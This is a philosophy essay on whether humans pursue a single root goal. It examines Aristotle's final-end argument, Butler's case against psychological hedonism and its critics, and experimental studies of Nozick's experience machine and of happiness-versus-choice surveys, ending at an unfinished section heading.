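# Do Humans Pursue One Root Goal or Many? Happiness, Pain, Survival and Other Candidates

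## What it would mean to have one root goal

A *root goal* would be a single thing for whose sake people pursue everything else. Some thinkers have held that people have one. In 1651 the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that the object of every voluntary act is the actor's own good. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, opened a book of 1781 by stating that pain and pleasure determine everything people do, a view that philosophers now call psychological hedonism. Writers who start from biology have proposed other candidates, including the release of some chemical in the brain, the survival of the body, and the spread of a person's genes. The rival view is that people have several goals that don't serve any further goal.

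The dispute is about what moves people, not what ought to move them. It is an old dispute, but people have offered rather little argument for their positions. May (2011) remarks in *Psychological Egoism* that Hobbes and Bentham mostly assumed their views.

### Ultimate and instrumental desires

A nurse who is asked why she works nights may say that nights pay better. She wants better pay so she can buy a house, and she wants a house so that her children have a garden and don't have to change schools again. If asked why she wants that for them, she runs out of answers around this point and says that she just does.

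Her desire for night shifts is an *instrumental desire*: she wants them only because she believes they will lead to something else she wants. Her desire that her children do well, if the questions do stop there, is an *ultimate desire*, a desire for something for its own sake. May gives pleasure and the avoidance of pain as the standard objects of ultimate desires, and adds that there may be many others. A person can also want the same thing in both ways. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, borrows the example of a cellist who plays both for the sake of playing and for the sake of the string quartet. So showing that someone wants a benefit she gets from an activity does not show that she wants the activity only as a means to that benefit.

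We can't tell from the nurse's answers about her job where her other chains of reasons end. Suppose she sings in a choir on Sundays and, when asked why, says that she loves singing. One chain then seems to end with her children and the other with singing. A believer in a root goal has to reply that both chains continue to the same further goal. This reply is coherent. People have motives that they fail to notice, so the nurse's own account doesn't settle the matter.

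The claim that people's own welfare is their one root goal is very strong, because it covers every ultimate desire that anyone has, and a single exception refutes it. May repeats an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, of a madman who wants a chimpanzees' tea party to take place in the cathedral. He might arrange for it in his will, so he doesn't want it for the fun of watching. If anyone has ever had a desire like that, people's own welfare is not the root goal. This would not show that anyone is altruistic, because the tea party doesn't benefit anyone else either.

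### Four claims that sound alike

The sentence "what people are really after is X" can express four different claims:

- People consciously aim at X. It is what they have in mind as the point of what they do.
- A mechanism in the brain steers by X. Some process registers X, or the prospect of it, and adjusts behaviour to get more, whether or not the person knows.
- People behave as if they were maximising X. An observer can describe their choices this way even if nothing inside them represents or pursues X. This is *as-if maximisation*.
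- Evolution selected for X. The traits behind the behaviour spread because they brought about X in earlier generations.

A guest at a birthday party takes a second slice of cake to please the aunt who baked it. Pleasing her is his conscious aim, but she also baked the bread, so that aim does not by itself explain why he chose the cake. A mechanism that responds to sweetness may explain it. Someone who had watched him at many parties might notice that he always takes cake over fruit and fruit over bread. They could assign the three foods the numbers 3, 2 and 1 and correctly describe him as maximising the number, even if no such number exists in his head. The usual evolutionary explanation for the human sweet tooth is that sweet foods gave our ancestors energy, which helped them survive and have children.

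Now suppose the aunt had used a calorie-free sweetener. She would still be pleased, the cake would still taste sweet, and the numbers would still fit the guest's choices, but the sweetener would supply none of the energy for which evolution selected the taste. Or suppose she had used sugar but had left the room and never learned that he took a second slice. He would have failed to please her, which was the one thing he was trying to do, but the cake would still taste sweet, the numbers would still fit his choices, and the sugar would still supply energy.

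Part of the trouble is that people use "why" to ask for different things. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes requests for evidence, for a cause and for a person's reason. If someone asks why the lights went out, "a fuse blew" gives a cause. If someone asks why a man left a lecture, "he needed more coffee" gives his reason for leaving. An answer about brain circuits or natural selection gives a cause, as the answer about the fuse does. It may correctly explain why the guest likes cake without describing what he was aiming at.

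### Aristotle's argument for a final end

*Nicomachean Ethics, Book I* contains one of the earliest and most famous arguments about a single final end. Aristotle begins by observing that every art, inquiry and action seems to aim at some good. Medicine aims at health, shipbuilding at a ship, and military strategy at victory. Some of these pursuits serve others. Bridle-makers work for riders, riders for generals, and generals for statesmen.

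Scholars have long argued over Aristotle's next sentence. He supposes that there is some end we want for its own sake, and that we want everything else for the sake of that end. He also supposes that we do not choose everything for the sake of something further, since the series would then go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain". He concludes that this end must be the chief good.

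Many readers take this sentence as an attempt to prove that such an end exists. On their reading, Aristotle argues that because every chain of purposes stops somewhere, there must be one place where they all stop. Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), criticised the proof on these grounds, as did Peter Geach. The inference is invalid. Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, points out that all fathers have a child, but it does not follow that some child has all the fathers.

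Logicians call the mistake a quantifier shift, because it consists in swapping "for every" and "there is":

- Premise: for every action *x* there is an end *y* such that *x* aims at *y* (∀*x* ∃*y*).
- Conclusion: there is an end *y* such that, for every action *x*, *x* aims at *y* (∃*y* ∀*x*).

The conclusion that all actions share one end entails the premise that every action has an end, but the premise doesn't entail the conclusion. If the nurse works for her children and sings for the sake of singing, each action has an end, but the two don't share one.

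Chains of purposes might not even have to stop, because, as Vranas points out, they could run in a circle. A man exercises in order to sleep well, sleeps well in order to work well, and works in order to pay for the gym. His reasons neither stop nor go on to infinity. The Aristotle scholars Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe have objected that such a man could get everything he desires and still gain nothing he really wants, because he wants none of it for itself. Vranas replies that he might also want some of the things in the circle for themselves. He may enjoy the exercise, for example. He would then have an ultimate desire, but his chain of reasons would still not stop anywhere. The threat of an infinite series is at best a reason to think that people have some ultimate desires, and it doesn't show how many they have.

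Aristotle himself may not have made this mistake. Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, argues that we need not read Aristotle as trying to prove that there is only one end. The sentence does start with "if", and a few chapters later Aristotle allows that there may be more than one. But the philosopher J. L. Ackrill pointed out that this defence leaves the remark about infinity with no role in the argument.

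Vranas, following a neglected paper by Michael Wedin, argues that Aristotle's two suppositions together yield exactly one chief good. The first is that we pursue every end for the sake of some end *h*, which means that every end other than *h* serves something further. The second is that some end serves nothing further, and that end can only be *h*. The reasoning is valid, but both premises remain suppositions, and a believer in a root goal needs to establish the first.

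The sentence can also be read as something closer to advice. *The Argument for a Final End in Nicomachean Ethics 1. 1-2* defends the view that Aristotle is telling rational people they do better to organise their lives around a final end, and that "empty" desire is possible but is a failure of practical reason. This fits a passage Hardie quotes from the *Eudemian Ethics*, where Aristotle calls it a sign of great folly not to organise one's life with some end in view, which would be an odd thing to say if everyone already did so.

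Aristotle has the beginnings of a separate argument in his hierarchy of pursuits, which runs from bridle-making up to politics. If every other pursuit were subordinate to politics, and politics had a single end, that end would govern them all. Hardie doubts that pursuits form such a simple hierarchy. People ride for enjoyment as well as for war, and a bridle-maker may ride to work, in which case riding and bridle-making each serve the other.

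### One dominant good or an inclusive set

Aristotle calls the final end *eudaimonia*, which is usually translated as "happiness" and means something like living well. He thought everyone agreed on the word but on little else. He says that most people identify happiness with pleasure, wealth or honour, and that the same man will identify it with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor. He also says we choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue both for themselves, since we would want them even if nothing came of them, and for the sake of happiness.

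Hardie separates two ideas that he thinks Aristotle conflated. A *dominant* end is one particular object, such as money, fame or science, that a person puts first in life. An *inclusive* end is a plan for getting as much as possible of the different things the person cares about. In Hardie's view, Aristotle sometimes moves tentatively towards the inclusive idea, but his official doctrine is that the final end is a dominant one, philosophy. Hardie rejects this doctrine because he thinks it is not worth giving up everything else you care about for one object, "even for philosophy".

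Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, read Aristotle as an inclusivist, for whom happiness consists of activities that are ends in themselves. He argued that we can pursue such an activity both for itself and for the sake of happiness because it is part of happiness, not a means to it, just as the first dance is part of an evening's dancing.

The text gives some support to each side, and the question is still open. Aristotle says that happiness lacks nothing and that we do not count it as one good thing among others, which suggests that it is a whole containing the other goods. But he also says that if there are several virtues, the human good is activity in accordance with the best and most *teleios* of them, a Greek word that can mean either "final" or "complete". Ackrill and many after him have objected that Aristotle bases this definition on the premise that reason is what distinguishes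 human beings, and that this premise covers all the virtues of reason, including practical ones. Baker (2021), in *A Monistic Conclusion to Aristotle's Ergon Argument*, replies that a single best virtue can follow from the premises, though he allows that this virtue might be a whole made up of the others.

Only a dominant end would be a root goal. A person with an inclusive end has several ultimate desires and a plan for fitting them together, so anyone who says "we all want happiness" in the inclusive sense accepts that people want many things for their own sake. In the dominant sense, the claim is much stronger, and Hardie thinks it is true of very few people. His examples are Disraeli's political ambition and Henry James's devotion to the novel, and he doubts that even such lives exclude a wide variety of other interests.

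Hardie also quotes Hobbes as denying that there is any "utmost aim". For Hobbes, felicity is a continual progress of desire from one object to the next. Yet he held that every voluntary act aims at the actor's own good. He could say both because he counted whatever a person desired as that person's good.

### Tests for a root goal

Hobbes's formula fits every possible set of goals, so it cannot show that people have only one. The same is true of the claim that everyone seeks to satisfy their own desires. May uses Williams's distinction between desiring the satisfaction of one's desire (wanting to get what one wants) and desiring one's own satisfaction (wanting to feel pleased). If Mother Teresa wanted the poor to be better off, she wanted that desire satisfied, but her goal was still for the poor to be better off. A theory with one goal is also simpler than a theory with many. May argues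 that simplicity can break a tie between theories that do equally well in other respects, but that it cannot replace evidence.

A serious candidate should therefore meet four conditions:

1. We can specify it without reference to what people choose.
2. We can measure it independently of their choices.
3. People give up other things for it, and never give it up except for more of it.
4. It predicts new choices, and does not merely redescribe old ones.

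Money is not a root goal, because people spend it on things like dinner with friends and expect no money back. Aristotle also rejected it, because wealth is merely useful, for the sake of something else. Money does meet some requirements for a root goal, since we can define and measure it, and people give up sleep and evenings at home to get it. Giving up money doesn't count against it when the person expects more money in return, as when a saver locks up $100 today to have $105 next year. This is true even of an investor who loses everything in a bad scheme, because what matters is what he expected to get.

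The condition about giving things up is the hardest to meet. Even if someone wants X more than anything else, she has at least one other ultimate desire if she will accept slightly less X in return for something that brings no X. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the ones a person prefers. Someone with consistent preferences never chooses a lower number over a higher one, so a utility function can seem to meet the condition about giving things up. But it fails the condition about specification if we worked out the numbers from her choices.

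Conditions of this kind also guard against explanations that would fit any behavior. May retells a story in which Abraham Lincoln was arguing that everyone is ultimately self-interested when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. When challenged, Lincoln said he had done it for his own peace of mind. That may be true, but if he had walked on, a defender of the theory could have said that he preferred to keep his boots dry. For "peace of mind" to be more than a label for whatever Lincoln did, we would need a way to tell beforehand which choice would give him more of it.

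## Pleasure as the object of every desire: Butler's argument and the replies

Bentham opened *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (printed 1780, published 1789) with the sentence "Nature has placed mankind under the governance of two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure." He added that these two alone determine what people ought to do and what they will do. Henry Sidgwick, in *Pleasure and desire* (1872), separated the two claims. Bentham's ethical claim was that a man ought to aim at the greatest happiness of people in general, while his psychological claim was that a man always aims at what appears to be his own greatest happiness and can't help doing so.

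The psychological claim is a form of *psychological hedonism*, the view that people's only ultimate desires are for their own pleasure and for the avoidance of their own pain. A psychological hedonist can agree that the nurse wants a garden for her children, but holds that she wants it only because she expects to feel good if they have one, or bad if they don't. Bentham sometimes claimed less. Sidgwick also quotes him as writing that self-regard is "predominant" in everyone, which allows for weaker desires of other kinds.

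Hedonism attracts people because getting what we want usually feels good, so the pleasure can seem to be what we were after. The nurse will be pleased when she moves into the house, and a man who has spent a year building a model ship will be pleased when he finishes it. In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick finds it curious that John Stuart Mill thought hedonism too obvious to dispute, while Joseph Butler, more than a century earlier, had treated the opposite view as a necessary truth.

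### The food and the stone

Butler was an English clergyman, and his argument comes from a sermon on loving one's neighbour. In the eleventh of his sermons of 1726, Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, distinguishes self-love, which is a general desire for one's own happiness, from particular desires for "external" things such as food, honour or the good of another person. He then claims that we could not enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone unless we already had an appetite for one more than the other. In steps:

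1. Eating food gives a person pleasure, and swallowing a stone does not.
2. Food gives pleasure because the person already has an appetite for food. She has no appetite for stones.
3. So the pleasure depends on an appetite that came before it.
4. That appetite is for food, and not for the pleasure of eating it.
5. So not every desire is a desire for pleasure.

Many philosophers have thought Butler's argument decisive. May quotes C. D. Broad, who wrote in 1930 that Butler had refuted the theory so thoroughly that he sometimes seems to be attacking a view already defeated.

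Butler's explanation in step 2 does not hold for every pleasure. Sugar tastes pleasant whether or not we wanted any, and a cool breeze on a hot day feels pleasant even to someone who had not thought of wanting one. Stewart (1992), in *Butler's Argument Against Psychological Hedonism*, reports a related question from J. L. Mackie, who asks why pleasure should require a prior desire when Butler admits that we can feel pain without one. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, therefore weakens the premise. He takes Butler to need only the claim that *some* pleasures arise because we have fulfilled a desire for something, and would not arise otherwise. This is plausible, since the news that a football club has won delights its supporters but not most other people.

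### Sober's objection

Even the weaker premise does not yield the conclusion. Sober (1992) argues that Butler's premises concern what people want, whereas hedonism is a theory of why they want it. May sets out the difference as two chains, in which an arrow means "caused":

- Desire for food → eating → pleasure
- Ultimate desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

In both chains the desire for food comes before the pleasure, and the pleasure depends on it. Butler has shown that people desire food, but not that this desire is ultimate. A hedonist believes it is instrumental.

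A board game illustrates the longer chain. Someone sits down to play because she expects to enjoy the evening, and she adopts the aim of winning for the sake of that enjoyment. As Butler would predict, winning pleases her only because she has been trying to win. But her expectation of pleasure produced the desire to win in the first place.

Tilley examines two ways of rescuing Butler. One comes from the Scottish jurist Lord Kames, who argued in 1751 that a good deed gratifies me only if I already want to do it, so I can't expect the gratification until I have the desire. If so, the expectation would come too late to produce the desire. But I may expect to enjoy something before I want it. If a friend I trust tells me that volunteering at a hospice is rewarding, I may come to want to volunteer because I believe her. Tilley also considers a more careful version, on which we have no *strong*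 evidence that we will enjoy something until we desire it. He rejects this too, because someone who has enjoyed many similar things has strong evidence that he will enjoy the next one.

The other way to defend Butler, which some scholars take, is to read him as attacking a different view, that every desire simply *is* a desire for pleasure. On this view, "I want a new watch" really means "I want the pleasure I connect with owning a new watch". Sober's objection does not apply here, since this view allows no instrumental desires for watches or food. But someone who holds it will read "an appetite for food" as "an appetite for the pleasure of eating", and on that reading Butler's conclusion does not follow. On any other reading they will reject his premise, so the argument assumes what it should prove. Tilley grants that it may still persuade people who have not made up their minds. Hardly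 anyone seems to have defended the view that every desire is a desire for pleasure in print, and the hedonism worth refuting is the kind that allows instrumental desires.

### What survives of the argument

Even if satisfying my desire pleased me, it does not follow that I desired the pleasure, because an action can have results that were not its aim. For example, a runner who wants to win a race also wears out her shoes without aiming to.

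Tilley thinks many people have a better argument in mind, one meant to make hedonism likely rather than prove it. We normally get pleasure when we fulfil our desires. Perhaps the best explanation is that we want only what we expect to enjoy, and that we are good at predicting what we will enjoy. If Butler's premise is true, there is another explanation, which is that some of the pleasure comes simply from getting what we wanted, whatever led us to want it. The nurse will be pleased when her children do well whether she wants this for their sake or for her own pleasure, so her being pleased is not evidence for one account over the other.

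So Butler removed the main reason people had for believing hedonism, but he didn't show that it was false. It is false if people ever want something other than pleasure for its own sake, and one way to find out whether they do is to look for people who knowingly give up pleasure. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick describes a man of weak self-control who has fasted too long and then eats more than he knows is good for him. He argues that we should expect this if people often act on impulses toward things other than their own happiness.

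The case counts against Bentham's claim that people always aim at what appears to be their own greatest happiness. It is weaker evidence against hedonism in general, because the man may want the pleasure of eating now, even if he suffers more for it later. Stewart points out that Butler, like many writers, uses "self-love" both for the desire for some pleasure and for the desire for the most pleasure over a whole life. People who overeat, smoke or put off going to the dentist do a poor job of maximising their lifetime pleasure, but they may still be pursuing pleasure or avoiding pain.

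Hedonists have also appealed to childhood. Adults use rewards and punishments to teach children to care about others, so perhaps caring about others always remains a means to rewards. Sidgwick replies to this kind of argument in *Methods of Ethics*. Even if our earliest appetites were all for pleasure, he writes, that would have little bearing on what adults want. For example, a man may take up the piano to please his parents and still play it long after they have died.

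### "You must have enjoyed it, since you did it"

David Hume asked what interest a fond mother could be pursuing if she ruins her health nursing her sick child, then dies of grief when the child's death frees her from the work. A hedonist can suggest that she would have felt even worse if she had left the child, which is a reasonable hypothesis and might be testable. But some defenders of hedonism say instead that she must have got some satisfaction from nursing the child, since she chose to do it.

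This defence has the same fault as the one in the story of Lincoln and the piglets. If the mother had left, it would imply that she got more satisfaction from leaving. "Satisfaction" now means whatever moved her to act, rather than a feeling she might not have had, so we learn nothing from hearing that she acted for satisfaction.

Butler had already answered a version of this argument, which calls all my desires self-love because they are my own and satisfying them pleases me. Everyone would then act from self-love by definition, but the definition would not remove the differences between people's motives. Butler says we would still need different words for a man who coolly works out what is to his advantage and a man who rushes into certain ruin for revenge or for a friend.

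The American philosopher Joel Feinberg suspected that people who think all action is selfish treat their theory as immune to evidence in this way. May replies that an untestable theory could still be true, and that the rival theory, that people have both self-interested and altruistic ultimate desires, faces the same difficulty. He also points out that hedonists can state exactly what would refute their theory, namely a single ultimate desire for something other than pleasure or the avoidance of pain. He is right about the theory, but his point does not defend anyone who argues for it by saying "you must have enjoyed it". Psychologists who study helping have looked for evidence beyond the choice itself by varying what helpers stand to gain.

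### Versions that experiments could refute

Another approach, taken by the philosopher Carolyn Morillo in *The Reward Event and Motivation* (1990), is to look for pleasure in the brain. As May describes her view, all motivation rests on "reward events" in the brain, which we ultimately desire because we find them intrinsically satisfying. She drew mainly on experiments with rats, which seemed to show that the brain's reward centre, the source of motivation, was also its pleasure centre. She admitted that the idea was "highly speculative".

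Her version would be false if researchers could change how hard an animal works for something without changing how much pleasure it gets, because the reward centre and the pleasure centre would then be different. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder argued in 2004 that the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues had since shown this in rats. On Schroeder's account, the reward centre can activate the pleasure centre indirectly, but the two are distinct.

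This is strong evidence against Morillo's theory, but weaker evidence against hedonism as such. A hedonist could say people pursue what they *expect* to enjoy, even if they turn out not to enjoy it. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, knew of no well-documented case of someone strongly wanting something they believed would bring no pleasure at all. He thinks only such a case would decisively refute the traditional view.

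Garson rejects the traditional view on other grounds, and proposes that pleasure controls which desires we keep. On his theory, the nurse may want her children to do well for their own sake, but the desire would fade if neither their doing well nor the thought of it ever pleased her. The thought alone can be enough to sustain a desire, so a monk can keep desiring sex all his life without ever having it.

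Garson finds some support in an experiment by the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson, who let a rat drink sugar water and made it nauseous a few hours later. The rat still went for the sugar water at the next opportunity, and stopped wanting it only after tasting it again and feeling sick. Garson thinks the rat wanted sugar water, and the bad feeling changed how strong that desire was. He concedes that a traditional hedonist could also explain the result, for instance by saying that the rat expected pleasure until it learned better. He also says his theory would be undermined if pleasure and the strengthening of desires turned out to be separate effects of a common cause, such as a dopamine signal, and pleasure did none of the strengthening.

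If Garson is right, a mechanism in the brain uses pleasure to guide behavior, but people still have many ultimate desires. Pleasure would not be a root goal, because people would not pursue everything else for its sake.

The philosopher of mind Peter Carruthers holds that feelings play a role in every choice but denies that pleasure is the goal. According to the publisher's summary of his 2024 book, *Human Motives*, he argues that when we consider an option, we feel some pleasure or displeasure at the thought of it, which makes the option attractive or repulsive. Someone who imagines visiting a friend in hospital may feel warmly about the idea and go. She need not have any belief about how much she will enjoy the visit. Carruthers thinks that hedonism follows if pleasure is an intrinsically good quality of experience. He argues that pleasure instead represents its object as good, somewhat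 as perception represents things in the world. On that account, the woman's warm feeling presents the visit as worth making, and she can want to make it for her friend's sake.

### The paradox of hedonism

Critics of hedonism also object that pleasure is hard to get by aiming at it. Butler wrote that "Disengagement is absolutely necessary to enjoyment", and that a person who fixes his attention on his own interest may miss pleasures that others are free to notice. He also made the stronger claim that happiness consists in satisfying particular desires, so a person who desired only his own happiness could not be happy at all. This claim requires all pleasure to come from satisfied desires, but a person can enjoy the taste of sugar without having wanted it.

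Mill reached a similar view, though he continued to believe that happiness was the end of life. He had read Bentham as a young man, and his *Autobiography* (1873) describes a mental crisis that changed his theory of life. He came to think that people could reach happiness only by not making it their direct end. They had to fix their minds on something else, such as the happiness of others or some art, and would find happiness along the way.

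Sidgwick named the problem the "Fundamental Paradox of Egoistic Hedonism" but took a milder view of it. In *Methods of Ethics*, he calls the pursuit of pleasure "practically self-limiting" rather than necessarily futile, meaning that a sensible person who wants pleasure will put it out of sight to some extent and attend to other things. He thought this was not very difficult once a person understands the danger.

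The paradox is a reason not to pursue pleasure single-mindedly, but it does not show that people ultimately want anything else. An insomniac may keep herself awake by trying hard to fall asleep, but she still wants to sleep. May makes the same point about a man who cares only for his own good and so ends up lonely and miserable. His ultimate desires are unfortunate for him, but they can still be self-interested.

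Mill's remedy threatens psychological hedonism more than the paradox does. He says that happy people follow an art or other pursuit "not as a means, but as itself an ideal end". If he is right about them, they ultimately desire something other than pleasure, and psychological hedonism is false. A hedonist has to reply that these people are mistaken about their own motives, and that a painter, for example, still paints for pleasure but keeps the pleasure out of mind, as Sidgwick advised. That reply would be hard to defend if the painter kept working after painting had stopped giving her any pleasure and she expected none from it in future.

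## Happiness: the experience machine and surveys of what people would choose

In *The Experience Machine*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagines a device that gives people any experience they want, so they can have the pleasure of an activity without doing it. The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She thinks and feels that she is writing a great novel or making a friend, and doesn't know she is in the tank. Every two years she comes out for a few minutes or hours to choose her next experiences from a large library. She doesn't need to stay out for other people's sake, because they can all plug in too.

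Nozick expects his readers to refuse, and infers that they care about more than their experiences. In steps:

1. The machine would give a person whatever experiences she wanted, including as much pleasure as she liked.
2. If people cared only about their experiences, they would plug in.
3. People would not plug in.
4. So people care about something besides their experiences.

He suggests that people want to do things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind or witty. And many want contact with a reality that people did not make. He then imagines other machines to supply what is missing, such as one that turns the user into whoever she would like to be and one that brings about any result in the world that she would have produced. He finds these disturbing too, because they would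 live people's lives for them.

In a 1989 version, Nozick has the user plug in for the rest of her life. Hedonists might reply that people want the pleasant feeling of being in touch with reality. Nozick answers that the machine could supply that feeling too, so wanting it is no reason to refuse. He adds an example that needs no machine. Few parents would wish their children a life of great satisfaction in which the children's friends secretly laughed at their work and their spouses secretly had affairs.

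Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine to argue against the theory that only pleasure is good for people. Refusing the machine bears more directly on psychological hedonism, which is a theory about what people want. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that people who refuse seem to prefer the option with less pleasure.

### The discovery pill

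The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky tells a similar story in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). He recalls meeting a futurist, Greg Stock, who expected pills that simulate the joy of scientific discovery to replace discovery itself. Yudkowsky said he would not take them. Stock replied that the pills would be far more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky agreed that they might be, and said he would therefore make sure never to take one.

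His answer is harder for a hedonist to explain away than a plain refusal would be, because he doesn't doubt that the pill would work. Like May, he points out that hedonism fails if people want even one thing besides happiness for its own sake, and he lists art, science, love, freedom and friendship among the things he values that way.

He still thinks experience matters. If a screensaver produced beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them, he would not value them. A scientific discovery has its full value for him only if it is real and somebody enjoys it. If other people's desires are like this, they might turn down research that gave them no joy, and also turn down the joy if it came without the research. In that case, even if nobody wanted an activity once the pleasure had gone, that would not show that pleasure was all they had wanted from it.

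Yudkowsky's evidence is his own report of what he would do. One reader replied that valuing discovery must make him happy, which is another form of the empty argument "you must have enjoyed it." A better objection is that people may be wrong about why they would refuse. Several researchers have tested this by changing Nozick's story.

### Changing the story

Most people refuse the original offer. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students of philosophy and marketing (84%) preferred reality. In a 2018 study by the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 71% refused a shorter version.

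Many of the students who turned Weijers down gave reasons that Nozick had tried to exclude. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of them rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break, and another 9% said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing". A hedonist could give either reason. About 38 of the 79 students refused for some other reason, or without a clear one. Some said they had responsibilities to others. In Nozick's scenario nobody would need them, but their answer hardly suggests that they cared only about their own pleasure.

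Training in philosophy does not seem to do much to prevent such distortions. In Löhr's (2018) *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the other participants misread or resisted the story. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son."

Felipe De Brigard reversed the experience machine scenario while he was a graduate student at the University of North Carolina. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates to imagine a stranger at the door who tells them that their whole life so far has been a computer program and offers to unplug them. When he told them nothing about their real life, 54% wanted to return to it. The share was 13% when he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and 50% when he said they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

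People would have left the machine in every case if they cared only about living in reality, and nearly all of them should have left for Monaco if they cared only about pleasure. De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they have, whether or not it is real, and that this attachment also explains why they refuse Nozick's machine. Psychologists call an unreasonable preference for things as they are *status quo bias*.

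His results are weaker evidence for this than they may look. The often-quoted 13% comes from the prison case, where comfort is reason enough to stay. De Brigard also asked his students to imagine that their current life, with its ordinary disappointments, was the one in the machine, whereas Nozick's machine offers a better life than the one people have. Leaving would also mean losing everyone they knew. *Experience machine experiments* reports an argument by the philosopher Basil Smith that people may stay to keep their relationships, and that this could be quite rational. In Smith's own version, which stressed that people would have to start life anew in reality, 71% stayed, compared with 59% in the most similar of De Brigard's cases.

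Weijers tried to remove any attachment to either the machine or reality. He asked students about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, switching between them without knowing it. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one permanently, and the students had to say which would be best for him, ignoring his family and assuming that the machine works perfectly. About 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% who would have plugged into Nozick's machine.

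Weijers made this change in stages, so we can estimate how much the status quo contributed. Removing distracting details from Nozick's story raised acceptance by about 16 percentage points. Asking students to choose for a stranger rather than themselves added another 12, and dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality added 12 more. Only the last change isolates the status quo, though choosing for a stranger may also weaken its effect, since people may feel less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own. In an earlier round of the experiment, 60% of 124 students chose the machine for a stranger who had already lived in one, and 48% of 93 chose it for a stranger who had not, which is also a 12-point difference. So the status quo seems to explain at least 12 points of the 84% refusal, and perhaps twice that, but not most of it.

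Even if attachment to the status quo explained all of people's reluctance to enter the machine, psychological hedonism would still face a problem. Someone who turns down a more pleasant life because she prefers the life she has is not pursuing as much pleasure as she can get. Attachment to the status quo fits hedonism only if it works through feelings, such as dread at the thought of the tank. Nozick told his readers to ignore any such distress, but some may not have managed to, just as people put off going to the dentist because they dread it. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, also suggests that people may be averse to risk. That would be compatible with hedonism, since a person who wants only pleasure may still turn down an offer that she thinks could go wrong.

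Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. The pill makes people feel wonderful but leaves them with their real friends and real work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats it as a different thought experiment, in which people keep contact with reality but give up having feelings that suit their situation. On that reading, the rise is little evidence about status quo bias. It is what we would expect if some people object to the machine because it would cut them off from the world.

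Weijers's Boris has a much better time in the machine, so people who choose it for him may still value reality but think the extra pleasure is worth more. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

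| Version of the story | Preferred reality |
|---|---|
| Nozick's machine (Weijers) | 84% |
| Nozick's machine, shortened (Hindriks and Douven) | 71% |
| Already in a machine, real life unknown (De Brigard) | 54% |
| Already in a machine, really in prison (De Brigard) | 13% |
| Already in a machine, really rich in Monaco (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Stranger, much happier in the machine (Weijers) | 45% |
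| Stranger, equally happy either way (Rowland) | 90% |

Rowland did not let people answer that the choice made no difference, which is what a hedonist would say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a serious flaw. But people with no preference should have split about evenly between the two boxes, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Another objection is that people lose no pleasure by choosing reality, so someone who is almost sure that only pleasure matters might still pick reality in case she is wrong.

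The Boris results also concern what is *best* for a stranger, which may differ from what people want for themselves. Still, the simplest reading of the two Boris studies is that people value both happiness and reality, and that many would give up reality for enough happiness. Happiness would then be an important goal, but not the only one.

### Sleep or money

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked about decisions more familiar than whether to enter an experience machine. They surveyed 2,699 people in the United States: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey, and 633 students at Cornell University. They wrote 13 scenarios, each with two options, and showed each person only some of them.

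In one scenario, respondents compared two jobs that differed only in pay and hours. One paid $80,000 a year and left time for about 7.5 hours of sleep a night. The other paid $140,000, but its unusual hours allowed only about 6. Respondents said which job they would choose and which would give them "a happier life as a whole". In other versions, the second question was about satisfaction with life, or about feeling happier in a typical week. Such questions measure what economists call *subjective well-being*, which is how happy or satisfied people say they are.

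Across all the surveys, people chose the option they expected to make them happier 83% of the time on average. In the job scenario, 87% of the waiting-room patients, 92% of the telephone sample and about three-quarters of the students did so.

People's choices differed from their predictions about happiness mostly in one direction. Of the patients, 12% expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the money, and only 1% did the reverse. Among the students, the figures were 23% and 1%. Some disagreement is to be expected because people tick the wrong box or change their minds between questions, but those differences should fall in both directions. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, people were more likely to choose the money than to say that it would make them happier.

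Agreement varied a great deal with the decision. Benjamin and colleagues expected only enjoyment to matter in a choice between a free sliced apple and a free sliced orange, and 95% of the students who expected to enjoy one more chose it. Agreement was much lower for a choice between an extremely interesting internship that does not advance the student's career and one that "will likely be boring" but will help in getting a job. About 35% of the students said they would be happier in the interesting internship but chose the boring one. Across all the scenarios and versions of the questionnaire, agreement ranged from well below 50% to above 95%. It was lowest in the scenarios modelled on what students had named as the important decisions in their lives.

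### What else people were choosing for

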